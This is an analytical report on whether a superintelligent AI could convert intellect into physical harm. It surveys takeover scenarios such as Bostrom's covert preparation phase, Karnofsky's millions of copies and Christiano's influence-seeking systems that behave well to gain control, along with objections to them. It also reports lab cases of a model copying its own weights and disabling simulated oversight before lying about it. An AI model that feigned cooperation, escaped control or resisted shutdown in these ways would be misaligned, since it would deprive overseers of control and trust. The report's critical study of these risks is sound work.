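# How a superintelligent AI could turn intellect into physical harm, and whether the case has been made

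## The argument for catastrophe and its disputed step

Some people who build artificial intelligence, and some philosophers and computer scientists outside the industry, believe it could one day kill everyone. They worry about superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans, or all humans together, at almost every mental task. The idea predates the industry. In 1965, Irving John Good wrote about a machine that could improve its own intelligence and then use each gain to make the next. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2008 that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life, according to Goedecke's September 2026 blog post, *They really do think AI might kill everyone*.

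Warnings of catastrophe from a superintelligent AI depend on a claim about what the AI would want and a claim about what it could do. Critics say that the people who issue these warnings argue for the first claim but merely assert the second. Since an AI is software, the critics want an explanation of how its thinking could lead to people's deaths in the physical world.

### The five premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, drew the usual reasoning together from the main books and papers. In their reconstruction, people fail to specify exactly what they want from an AI. The AI has reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. It improves itself until it far outstrips its makers, it resists correction, and by then nobody can regain control. Laid out so that the physical part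 is visible, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. The superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it has goals that conflict with what people want.
3. It can obtain physical means: whatever lets a decision change the material world, such as money, hired people, machines, factories, laboratories or weapons.
4. It can use those means faster, or more secretly, than people can respond.
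5. Its doing so ends in human extinction or in the permanent loss of human control.

The rest of this report takes the first two premises as given and tests the others, though many people would not grant those two. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, said in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Her doubt is serious, but it concerns the AI's goals. Even if she is wrong and the AI is hostile or indifferent to whether people live, the argument still depends on the disputed step from superhuman mental ability to the power to do physical harm on a large scale.

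### Ability, means and power

The step is easy to miss in the usual telling. At the last stage of the reconstruction by Swoboda and colleagues, the AI is far better than people at strategic planning, processing speed, memory, pattern recognition and persuasion. From this they infer that it could manipulate complex systems and exploit unknown vulnerabilities, and that people would find it "virtually impossible" to take back control. Every item on the list of advantages is mental. Persuasion at least reaches other people, and through them it might reach a good deal else, but the inference covers a lot of ground in very few sentences. (They were summarising a literature, and did not set out to defend each link in it.)

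Three terms help separate the stages. *Ability* is what a system can work out or do with information. *Physical means* are the things in the third premise. *Power* is the capacity to bring about an outcome even when others resist. An engineer who can design a bridge has ability, and the steel, money and crew needed to build it are physical means. She has power in the matter only if she can get the bridge built even if the town council opposes it. Ability can help her raise the money and win over the council, so the concepts are easy to confuse, but even an excellent engineer may never get anything built.

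The argument also varies in how much ability it assumes. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, by the blogger behind internetofbugs, objects that the field's terms are ambiguous. It quotes the definition of superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares: "smarter than any living human, smarter than humanity collectively". The two halves of that definition describe very different levels of ability. An AI that outdoes any single person still faces millions of people who specialise and cooperate, and who already own the factories. An AI that outthinks all of them together would be much better able to overcome that disadvantage, though neither level of intelligence by itself gives it control of any machines.

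### Three different outcomes

Ignoring the "or" in the last premise causes much confusion. *Extinction* is the death of every human. *Disempowerment* is the permanent loss of human control, whether or not anyone dies. *Catastrophe* is mass harm from which humanity could recover.

An argument that AI could cause harm may succeed for one outcome and fail for another, so anyone who offers one should say whether they mean catastrophe, extinction or disempowerment. If a hostile AI cut off the electricity supply of every industrial country for several months, very large numbers of people would die. Showing that an AI could do this would therefore establish the case for catastrophe. It would not establish the case for extinction, because many people already live without mains electricity and would go on doing so. It probably would not establish the case for disempowerment either, because the AI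 would have cut off power to its own data centres and the survivors could rebuild without it. An AI that gained lasting control of the world's governments and armies, however, would disempower humanity even if it harmed nobody.

Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides of the debate using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. The philosopher Toby Ord counts permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia as existential risks alongside extinction, but Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving the term for extinction, since that is what most of the AI debate is about. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, was more careful than most in a statement that appeared in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently,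 and if that happens "most people could die". He presents the deaths as a possible result of losing control, not an expected one, and "most people" is short of extinction.

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the most likely outcome is that an AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. The AI would not need malice to do this, but it would need industry on a planetary scale. This version of the argument therefore assumes the least about the AI's motives but the most about its physical means.

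Goedecke thinks the distinction hardly matters in practice, because a government that expected AI to kill 99% of people would adopt the same policies as one that expected it to kill everyone. This is persuasive as a point about policy, but it isn't evidence that AI could kill everyone, because reaching the last and most isolated people may take means that killing the majority does not. Goedecke answers that an AI able to kill almost everyone could probably "finish the job somehow", but critics of the argument object to this kind of unexplained "somehow".

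### Four versions of the objection

People doubt the disputed step for different reasons, so a good answer to one objection can be useless against another.

The simplest objection is that the AI has no body. As Goedecke puts the layman's version, these are computer programs in a data centre, so how could they kill anyone, and wouldn't someone just turn them off? He replies that a sufficiently capable system would pretend to be doing useful work, or copy itself to a place where nobody would switch it off. This explains how the AI could avoid being shut down, but to kill anyone it would still need some way of getting people or machines to act for it.

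Other critics accept that an AI might hire people or commandeer machines, but argue that thought cannot replace experiment. Much of what an inventor needs to know about the physical world is not written down and has to be measured. An AI that reasons a thousand times faster than a metallurgist must still wait to see whether a new alloy cracks. This is an argument against scenarios in which the AI wins by inventing something, but it applies much less to those in which the AI uses weapons, machines or organisations that already exist.

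Another objection is that acting in the world takes time. The AI professor Toby Walsh makes this point in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026), where he discusses Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that turns all available matter into paperclips. Walsh thinks the story confuses intelligence with power. He argues that paperclip factories need planning permission, interest groups would go to court, and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. His example is somewhat weak because it assumes an AI that works openly and obeys the law, whereas the fourth premise allows for secrecy. But secrecy would not remove every delay, since concrete would still have to set and ore would still have to be transported. A *bottleneck* is a slow step like these that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

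The last objection is that the AI depends on the people it would kill. Human workers run the power stations, make the chips and replace the parts that fail. Until AI systems reach *self-sufficiency*, the ability to keep their power, chips and machines running without human labour, an AI that killed everyone would eventually stop running too. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, include survival without human maintainers among their four requirements for extinction. The objection works only if the AI cares about its own continued operation. Those who fear AI usually argue that it would, because a system that no longer exists cannot pursue its goals. The objection also applies mainly to extinction. An AI that needs human labour has a reason to keep people alive and working, but it could still disempower them.

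Defenders of the argument usually reply that AI could advance quickly. In a *fast takeoff*, AI would go from roughly human level to superintelligence within days, months or a few years, leaving people little time to prepare. The *hockey-stick argument* is that some curves stayed flat for a long time and then turned sharply upward, so a similar jump in AI's abilities or power is coming.

Another reply declines to say how a superintelligence would cause harm, on the grounds that people cannot foresee what it would do. Walsh, who finds this reply annoying, illustrates it in his commentary for the Australian Human Rights Institute with a family dog that cannot imagine thermonuclear war. Defenders often compare the situation to chess, where a beginner who plays a champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. But the beginner knows that the champion starts with a full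 set of pieces, and the third premise concerns whether the AI would have any equivalent. Not knowing the method is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that a method exists.

### "How, exactly?" in September 2026

This was mostly an argument among specialists until the second week of September 2026. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, resigned. He then wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

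That night two senior colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on scalable oversight, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". TechSpot reported that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

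Coxon did say something about means. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that he predicted AI would soon be able to break into any computer system, transform any field overnight and "acquire real power and resources". He stated the third premise and dismissed the objection about experiment in a few words each. A social media post is no place for a proof, but more than 100 million people saw this one overnight, and by 10 September Forlini (2026), writing in *Fortune*, counted over 150 million views. She complained that Coxon had not told anyone what to do. Her colleague Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that the warning itself was not new.

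On 9 September, Axios asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. It described two broad paths, people weaponising AI and people losing control of it, then listed what a rogue system might do "in theory", which was to evade oversight, replicate, develop weapons, attack infrastructure and centralise power. The list includes kinds of harm, but no explanation of how the system would get from one to the next or what it would need along the way. Brown (2026) covered the subject for Scripps News on 17 September in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Walsh's commentary followed later that month, with five scenarios ordered from vaguest to most precise.

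The editors at Axios had conceded on the first morning that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but they still thought it reckless to dismiss people who see models before the public does. Early access is a fair reason to listen to Coxon, Hubinger and Marks about how capable the next systems will be. But they can't learn from it how quickly a factory can change hands or an army can react, so it is a weaker reason to defer to them on the disputed step.

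### What the International AI Safety Report found

Axios said that doomsday was not yet possible, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think the effects could range from the marginalisation of humanity to its extinction. For loss of control to occur, AI systems would need sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people would have to deploy the systems where they have, or can gain, the opportunity to do damage.

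Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, but they failed on longer work, lost track of their progress and adapted badly to obstacles. They could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. In at least one laboratory study, a model did copy what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server, and models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. A real loss of control would require a system to combine such abilities over a long period outside the laboratory, which no system then available could do. But the length of task that agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

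Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant capabilities, among them deception, persuasion, planning and self-replication, all of which are things a system does with information. They discuss physical means under the condition about deployment, which includes access to energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing, and permission to execute code or make payments. On this account, people give an AI much of its reach, which is a more ordinary route to physical means than most of the scenarios in the press.

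The evidence behind the assessment ends before December 2025, so it was already a poor guide to "today's systems" when Axios cited it nine months later. On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, announced a finding in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. That summer, AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI had broken into the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system.

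The panel used a looser definition, under which control is lost once people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. In this case, people did stop the system. The breach was also an attack by software on software, and did not involve the physical means described in the third premise. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

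## How an AI without a body might obtain physical means

The intrusion at Hugging Face took place entirely inside computers. To harm people on a large scale, an AI would need something outside them, and writers who take the danger seriously give two accounts of how it might get it. On the *acquisition* account, the AI gathers physical means without the knowledge of the people who hold them, or against their wishes. On the *handover* account, people put AI in charge of firms, infrastructure, robots and armies because it does the work better or more cheaply than they do. The same AI might be given many of these means and take the rest. But the two accounts rest on different assumptions and face different criticisms.

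### Acquisition

Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six strategically important tasks at which an AI might far outdo people, which he calls "cognitive superpowers": improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology and earning money. An AI that was good enough at improving itself could use that skill to develop the other five.

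Bostrom divides a takeover into four phases. At first, human programmers do most of the work of improving the AI. Once the AI is better at this than they are, it improves itself until it is superintelligent. It then prepares in secret, pretending to cooperate while it builds up resources. When it is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly.

The disputed step falls almost entirely within the secret preparation phase. The earlier phases concern the AI's ability, and the description of the open phase assumes it already has power. During the preparation, the AI has to use money, hired people, persuasion and networked machines to turn its ability into power that can withstand resistance. This is less mysterious than critics suggest, because the skills Bostrom lists include persuading people and earning money, which can both get other people to work for the AI. He is vaguer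 about the amounts involved. An AI might hide some rented servers, but a large industrial base has suppliers, power bills and neighbours, so secrecy gets harder as the AI gathers more. If it relied on existing machines and weapons, it would have less to hide but would depend on how badly their owners guard them.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes an AI that is only about as capable as a person working remotely. In his argument, the threat comes from the number of copies. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky supposes that training takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. A company that used the same amount of computing again could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. It could instead run about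 300 million copies for a year, equal to around 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more hardware and more copies.

The inputs to Karnofsky's headcount are rough. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of the central estimate in the report he took it from, and using that estimate would cut the headcount to 30 million, which is still a lot of skilled workers. A more serious difficulty is that the copies would run on other people's computers, with only an internet connection to the outside world. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and he thinks people would be right to worry. He expects the copies to recruit human allies through payment, deception or threats, secure property where nobody could shut them down, and use robots and military equipment that people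 had already put under AI control. He calls this part speculative. He also openly assumes that the copies would coordinate against humanity, which their number alone does not establish.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagines a smaller but much more talented population than Karnofsky's. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when 50 million such people appear somewhere in the world, thinking ten times as fast as we do. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

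Amodei regards the lack of a body as the best counterargument, but he answers it in a couple of sentences. He says AIs could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up robotics research or build their own robots. He also doubts that they would need to be physically present, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. A footnote adds that AIs could manipulate people or pay them. Payment is the most convincing of these suggestions because it requires no new machines, although people who will do a small job for a stranger, such as delivering a parcel, usually won't agree to fight a war.

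Calling the AI a "country" also assumes some of what the argument has to show. Amodei compares his AI country with Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, but those states had land, mines, arms factories and millions of soldiers. A data centre relies on someone else's territory and electricity. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei criticises pessimists for treating "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof that AI will seek power, but his own argument that AI could win if it tried is not much more detailed.

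### Handover

Paul Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* offers two alternatives to the story in which a malicious AI takes its makers by surprise, which he thinks is probably not how things will go wrong. In the slower one, AI becomes very good at reaching goals that people can measure, and those goals drift away from the ones people care about. Police forces reduce the number of complaints instead of the number of crimes. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Many people do get richer for a while, so experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Eventually human reasoning cannot compete with the systems that run society, and attempts at reform fail.

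In the faster story, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They score well because good work gets them more to do, and they keep behaving well as long as it helps them gain influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off failures that spread from one automated system to the next, and afterwards people cannot get rid of the systems that have stopped obeying them. Christiano adds a version without any visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and it is ignored. The leaders panic and try to respond, but they have to act through the same automated institutions.

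In these stories, people automate the army themselves, so nobody has to explain how the AI got one. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman complained that its wording made people think the scenarios involved no robot armies seizing control. Christiano replied that he had meant control of the military as a central example of influence. He still expected failure to come before robots could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than by losing a war.

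Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people may lose control even if no AI schemes and every AI does what its owner asks. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without human labour and thought. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does the work, money no longer flows mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what those workers would have bought.

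Governments would change for similar reasons. A state that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' taxes and tends to be less accountable to them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state that lives on the profits of AI. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow him. Automated forces would remove that check and could predict and suppress unrest. This part of the paper bears most directly on physical means, and its argument does not depend on the AI wanting anything in particular.

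Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people remain comfortable but have less and less influence over what happens, from a severe one, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the severe case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and the supply chains that keep people alive shrink because they are no longer profitable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same path, from widespread use of AI, through the loss of paid work, to people who cannot afford to survive. A government could interrupt this by taxing the AI companies and giving the money to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people who live on state support have less influence over the state than people who fund it. That is a good reason to worry about disempowerment, but it would lead to extinction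 only if the state also stopped paying and nobody could make it start again.

If people choose to give AI physical means, the disputed step from ability to power happens slowly and in public. Lacking a body matters little when firms are buying machines for the AI to control. The planning permission and court cases that Toby Walsh points to also matter less, because the people who want the factory will apply for permission themselves. The AI's dependence on human workers remains a protection for longer, until machines can do those jobs too. This account fits Bengio and colleagues' finding that much of an AI's reach comes from how people deploy it.

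Defenders of the handover account still have to explain why people would keep handing over control, and Jedlička (2026) thinks they have not. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* only ever make matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people have interpreted new technologies in the past, organised for and against them, and changed their course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through. However, he also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself provoke serious conflict, possibly before the AI arrives.

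Kulveit and colleagues anticipated some of this. They expect companies and governments that resist to lose out to those that do not, and Christiano likewise writes that states that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. The disagreement is about how strong competition is compared with politics. Neither side has settled it, because Jedlička describes his historical parallels as mainly heuristic, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how much resistance it would take to stop the process.

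People may later be unable to reverse a choice that they could reverse this year. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have no alternative to it and it could stop them from dismantling it. By then, most of those "doing anything in the world" would be AIs that did not want the change undone. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely danger was a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. They might still have the legal right to switch everything off but have no idea what would happen if they did.

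### What chess can prove

The handover argument describes a route to physical means. People who expect an AI to seize what it needs often offer a comparison with chess instead of a route. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind revealed in 2017, taught itself chess in less than 24 hours and decisively beat the leading chess program. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's grandmasters taking a day over each move against AlphaZero, and its author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero. Making that bet doesn't require knowing the moves. In the parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a chess player called Mr Humman gives many reasons why a stronger rival cannot be much better than he is, but refuses to bet on beating that rival.

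The argument is sound for chess, but in chess the rules are fixed, both sides start with equal material and both can see the whole board, and none of this is true of the real world.

The equal material in chess matters most here because the third premise is about it. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried to find out how many pieces the program Stockfish would have to give up before he could beat it. He put his chance of winning on equal terms at 1 in 1.3 million. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, with every 400 points of difference multiplying the odds by ten, so his estimate implies a gap of about 2,450 points. One rule of thumb values a pawn at around 200 points. By that measure, losing a queen would reduce a program rated 3,500 to about 1,500, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it comfortably. An amateur like titotal would need an advantage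 of more than a queen. The conversion is crude, and a program trained to play without its queen would probably do better than this estimate suggests. Still, even in chess, superhuman skill can make up for only a limited amount of missing material, and an AI with no physical means starts with hardly any.

Defenders can reply that this underrates the AI, because the world's rules are looser than those of chess. An AI might hire people, which would give it more pieces and perhaps take some from the other side. Looser rules also allow more moves that the weaker player has never considered. But the AI's opponents have more freedom too, and could try to unplug it, which the rules of chess do not let Stockfish's opponents do. Lohn (2020), in *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War*, points out that opponents in war do not have the same pieces or moves. A side that cannot match the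 enemy's computers may retreat, jam the enemy's communications, or move the fight into situations for which those computers have little data.

Lohn also thinks that computers help the underdog by finding playable options in positions that people had written off. He describes a game from the 2018 world championship in which Fabiano Caruana, playing Black, used a surprising move that his computers had helped him find, though it may have been weaker than the standard ones. Magnus Carlsen, the champion, was so worried about what else Caruana had prepared with computers that he later passed over what he saw as "the perfect combination". If AI favours the underdog, it should help a badly equipped AI, but it should also help a badly outmatched human army that has its own AI.

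Hidden information limits both sides, and it may limit the cleverer one more. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the computer scientist Neil Lawrence on how quickly uncertainty builds up when anyone tries to predict further ahead. A commenter on the LessWrong version of titotal's experiment, *when do brains beat brawn in chess*, argues that in a struggle over the world, great uncertainty means intelligence helps on average over many contests but might not decide any single one. A brilliant meteorologist, for example, can hardly beat anyone else at predicting the weather on a given day next year. The commenter adds that controlling the planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it that far ahead. This could help defenders of the argument, since an AI that can correct its course does not need to foresee everything. But controlling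 the weather would take enormous physical means, and whether an AI could obtain such means is the question in dispute.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 that has to fight a modern army, which avoids the problem of equal material. The riders could not name the weapon that would kill them, but anyone who knew both armies would be sure of the result. This is a better analogy than chess for technological surprise, but it works so well because the modern army arrives with its tanks, ammunition and fuel. If only the army's engineers arrived, with their knowledge but none of their equipment, the result would be much less certain. They would first have to persuade the ironmasters of 1825 to work for them, and then spend years making the tools needed to make other tools. They might win in the end. The chess and cavalry arguments give little support to the third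 premise, but they do support the fourth, that an AI with adequate means could outmanoeuvre people who don't know what is coming.

### The burden of proof

It is not quite fair to ask for a specific route and then reject each answer as far-fetched, because every detail added to a story is one more thing that has to come true. Christiano's *What failure looks like* says that "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly offer their story of an AI called Sable as an illustration, not a forecast. The first commenter on Christiano's post argued that the risk is spread over many scenarios and that no single one accounts for most of it.

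How much a long list of scenarios strengthens the case depends on whether the scenarios fail independently. For illustration, suppose there were twenty independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Now suppose that all twenty require the AI to control a large number of factories, and that it has a 10% chance of managing this. The total can't exceed 10%, however many routes with the same requirement are added. Critics suspect that most of the scenarios depend on the same difficult step, so adding more that require it doesn't answer their objection.

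Bostrom argues that any scenario a human can devise gives only a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could reach its goal, since the AI would think of something at least as good. He is right if the human's scenario would work, but a scenario that would fail because nobody would sell the AI the machines it needs doesn't set a lower bound.

Withholding details is also defensible, because a workable plan for mass killing would be useful to people as well as to AIs. But an argument about physical means does not need a plan. It could use figures on what share of industry AI systems can already direct, how quickly companies are giving them authority to spend money, or how long a government takes to notice and respond when something goes wrong. These would be useful evidence about the third and fourth premises without helping anyone hurt people.

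The burden of proof depends on what someone is claiming and what they propose to do. A person who is almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone should explain, at least in outline, how it could physically do so. A person who is certain that it could not also has a heavy burden, because they have to rule out every route, including those in which people hand over control. A company that wants to build a superintelligence is more like a drug manufacturer, which we expect to produce evidence of safety before it sells a new drug, without asking the public to explain first how the drug would kill them. The comparison is imperfect because regulators have decades of experience with harmful drugs and none with superintelligence. But it does show that an incomplete argument can justify caution while falling well short of justifying confidence that superintelligence would kill everyone.

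### Intelligence without position

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, challenge the disputed step most directly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the concern should be power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Humans have gained an enormous amount of power over the past few thousand years by building technology, with roughly the same brains. People will go on using new technology, including AI, so an AI should be compared with people equipped with AI rather than with an unaided human mind.

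Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines can outclass people at many real tasks as thoroughly as they do at chess. They think trained humans are already close to the limit of what is possible in forecasting political events and in persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments can test the claim about persuasion, which matters here because a bodiless AI is supposed to get its first helpers by persuading them.

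One objection to the idea that people will hand control to an AI is that organisations will not trust a system with anything important until it has proved reliable on less critical work. Christiano's account of influence-seeking AI directly challenges this, because such a system would do excellent work on the less critical jobs in order to get the critical ones. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy would reward them for seeming so. The objection therefore depends largely on whether testers can tell a reliable system from one that is behaving well only until it gains more control. A good record is weaker evidence about an AI that knows it is building one, but it still has some value, because even an AI that had to behave well for years to gain trust has done so.

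The researcher Katja Grace made a complementary argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks brought to him from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people have accumulated and from systems that let millions of them cooperate. On this view, we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any human to invent better weapons than those of a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them.

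This is a strong reply to stories about a lone genius in a box, but it mostly does not apply to Karnofsky's scenario, because 300 million cooperating copies would be a society. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. Her argument is stronger on what society allows an AI to do. Bob's power depends on being able to own things, sign contracts and be taken seriously. If AI systems cannot hold property and their wages go to their owners, their brilliant work makes the owners rich. People might also prefer a slightly less capable tool that they understand to an agent they cannot trust.

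Grace offers some evidence that intelligence does not reliably beat other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elephants do not rule over gnats despite being more intelligent. She doubts that humans are too similar to one another for the comparison to tell us much about superintelligence. Human ability varies a great deal, at least at chess, where she notes that the best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while the distance from random moves to amateur play may be as little as 400 points or as much as 2,800. Even so, nobody has observed a mind as far above Einstein as Einstein was above a chimpanzee, and income among humans may be a poor guide to what such a mind could do. Grace also wonders how much better than people it is possible to be. The room for improvement is probably large for tasks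 that depend on thinking time, and smaller where the outcome is chaotic or people already do nearly as well as anyone could.

Her most provocative comparison is with corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power and do things no individual could, so an argument that superhuman agents with the wrong goals will destroy us seems to apply to them as well. Yet most people regard them as a manageable problem. The natural answer is that corporations are made of people, who need to eat and can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues would agree, and would add that automation removes exactly this restraint. The comparison is therefore much less reassuring about a company with no employees than about companies as they are today.

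### Rivals and defenders

In practice there would be many AI systems with different owners, and some would be guarding the money, machines and weapons that a hostile one wanted. The arguments above mostly leave this out, treating AI as one side and humanity as the other. Karnofsky accepts that this is a reasonable objection, but thinks it fails if the AIs would rather cooperate with each other than with us, because what matters then is the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of the humans. When a reader asked why AIs would share goals at all, he replied that there was no clear answer, though systems developed in very similar ways might well resemble one another more than they resemble people.

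Another exchange, in the comments on Christiano's post, deals more directly with whether AI systems would need to coordinate to seize power. One reader argued that the most influential AI systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. The reader added that every world leader could in theory launch a coup on the same day, but nobody worries about this because they have no way to coordinate. Another reader cited the Chinese Warlord Era of the early twentieth century, when central authority had weakened and many military commanders seized power in the same period, each for his own reasons and with little agreement between them.

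But the warlords already had soldiers. Their example shows that AIs in charge of armies might be able to turn on the people who put them there without a conspiracy, which supports the handover account. An AI that began with nothing would still have to get past defenders who were using AI to look for it. *What failure looks like* warns that such defences work only while the defender can outthink the intruder. Past that point, people would have to automate the defence as well, and they would need some way to tell whether it was still working for them.

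## Whether thinking can replace experiment

In many of the best-known takeover stories, the AI wins by inventing something. The objection that thinking cannot replace experiment applies mainly to these stories, and how strong it is depends on how much an inventor can learn without a laboratory.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named the objection in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. Thinkism is the belief that enough cleverness will solve any problem. Kelly imagines an AI smarter than any human turning up on the web on 12 February 2045, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" would happen the next day.

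He argues that nobody could work out how a cell ages just by reading everything biologists have published, because the answer depends on measurements they haven't made. Physicists who became a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things are also slow, because cells and animals grow at their own pace. A computer can simulate a cell much faster than real time, but somebody has to check the simulation against real cells, and the check can go no faster than those cells do.

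Kelly claims that an AI can't deduce certain facts from what people already know, however long it thinks, and that getting those facts takes time. If he is right only about time, an AI could still get them by waiting. He accepts that an AI would speed up science and ask questions no human would, but he rules out a flood of discoveries within the first day or the first year. His essay is therefore a good argument that an AI couldn't conquer the world overnight with a new technology, but a much weaker argument that it couldn't do so over ten years.

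A shorter post, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, is less convincing. In it, Kelly contrasts intelligence with creativity, imagination and perseverance, and observes that the most innovative ideas in science don't always come from the smartest people. That may well be true of scientists, but a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at having ideas, and a program can keep trying for as long as it is kept running. Kelly also lists data and experience, which are the only items on the list that a superintelligence would still have to get from outside.

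### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker raised the same objection in the autumn of 2026, during a public quarrel with Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Alexander had challenged him to a debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and made his case in writing instead.

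His first argument is mostly about what intelligence is. He thinks people who predict doom wrongly treat it as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing AI. In his view, any real intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He then adds Kelly's point, that every such system is "inherently limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation".

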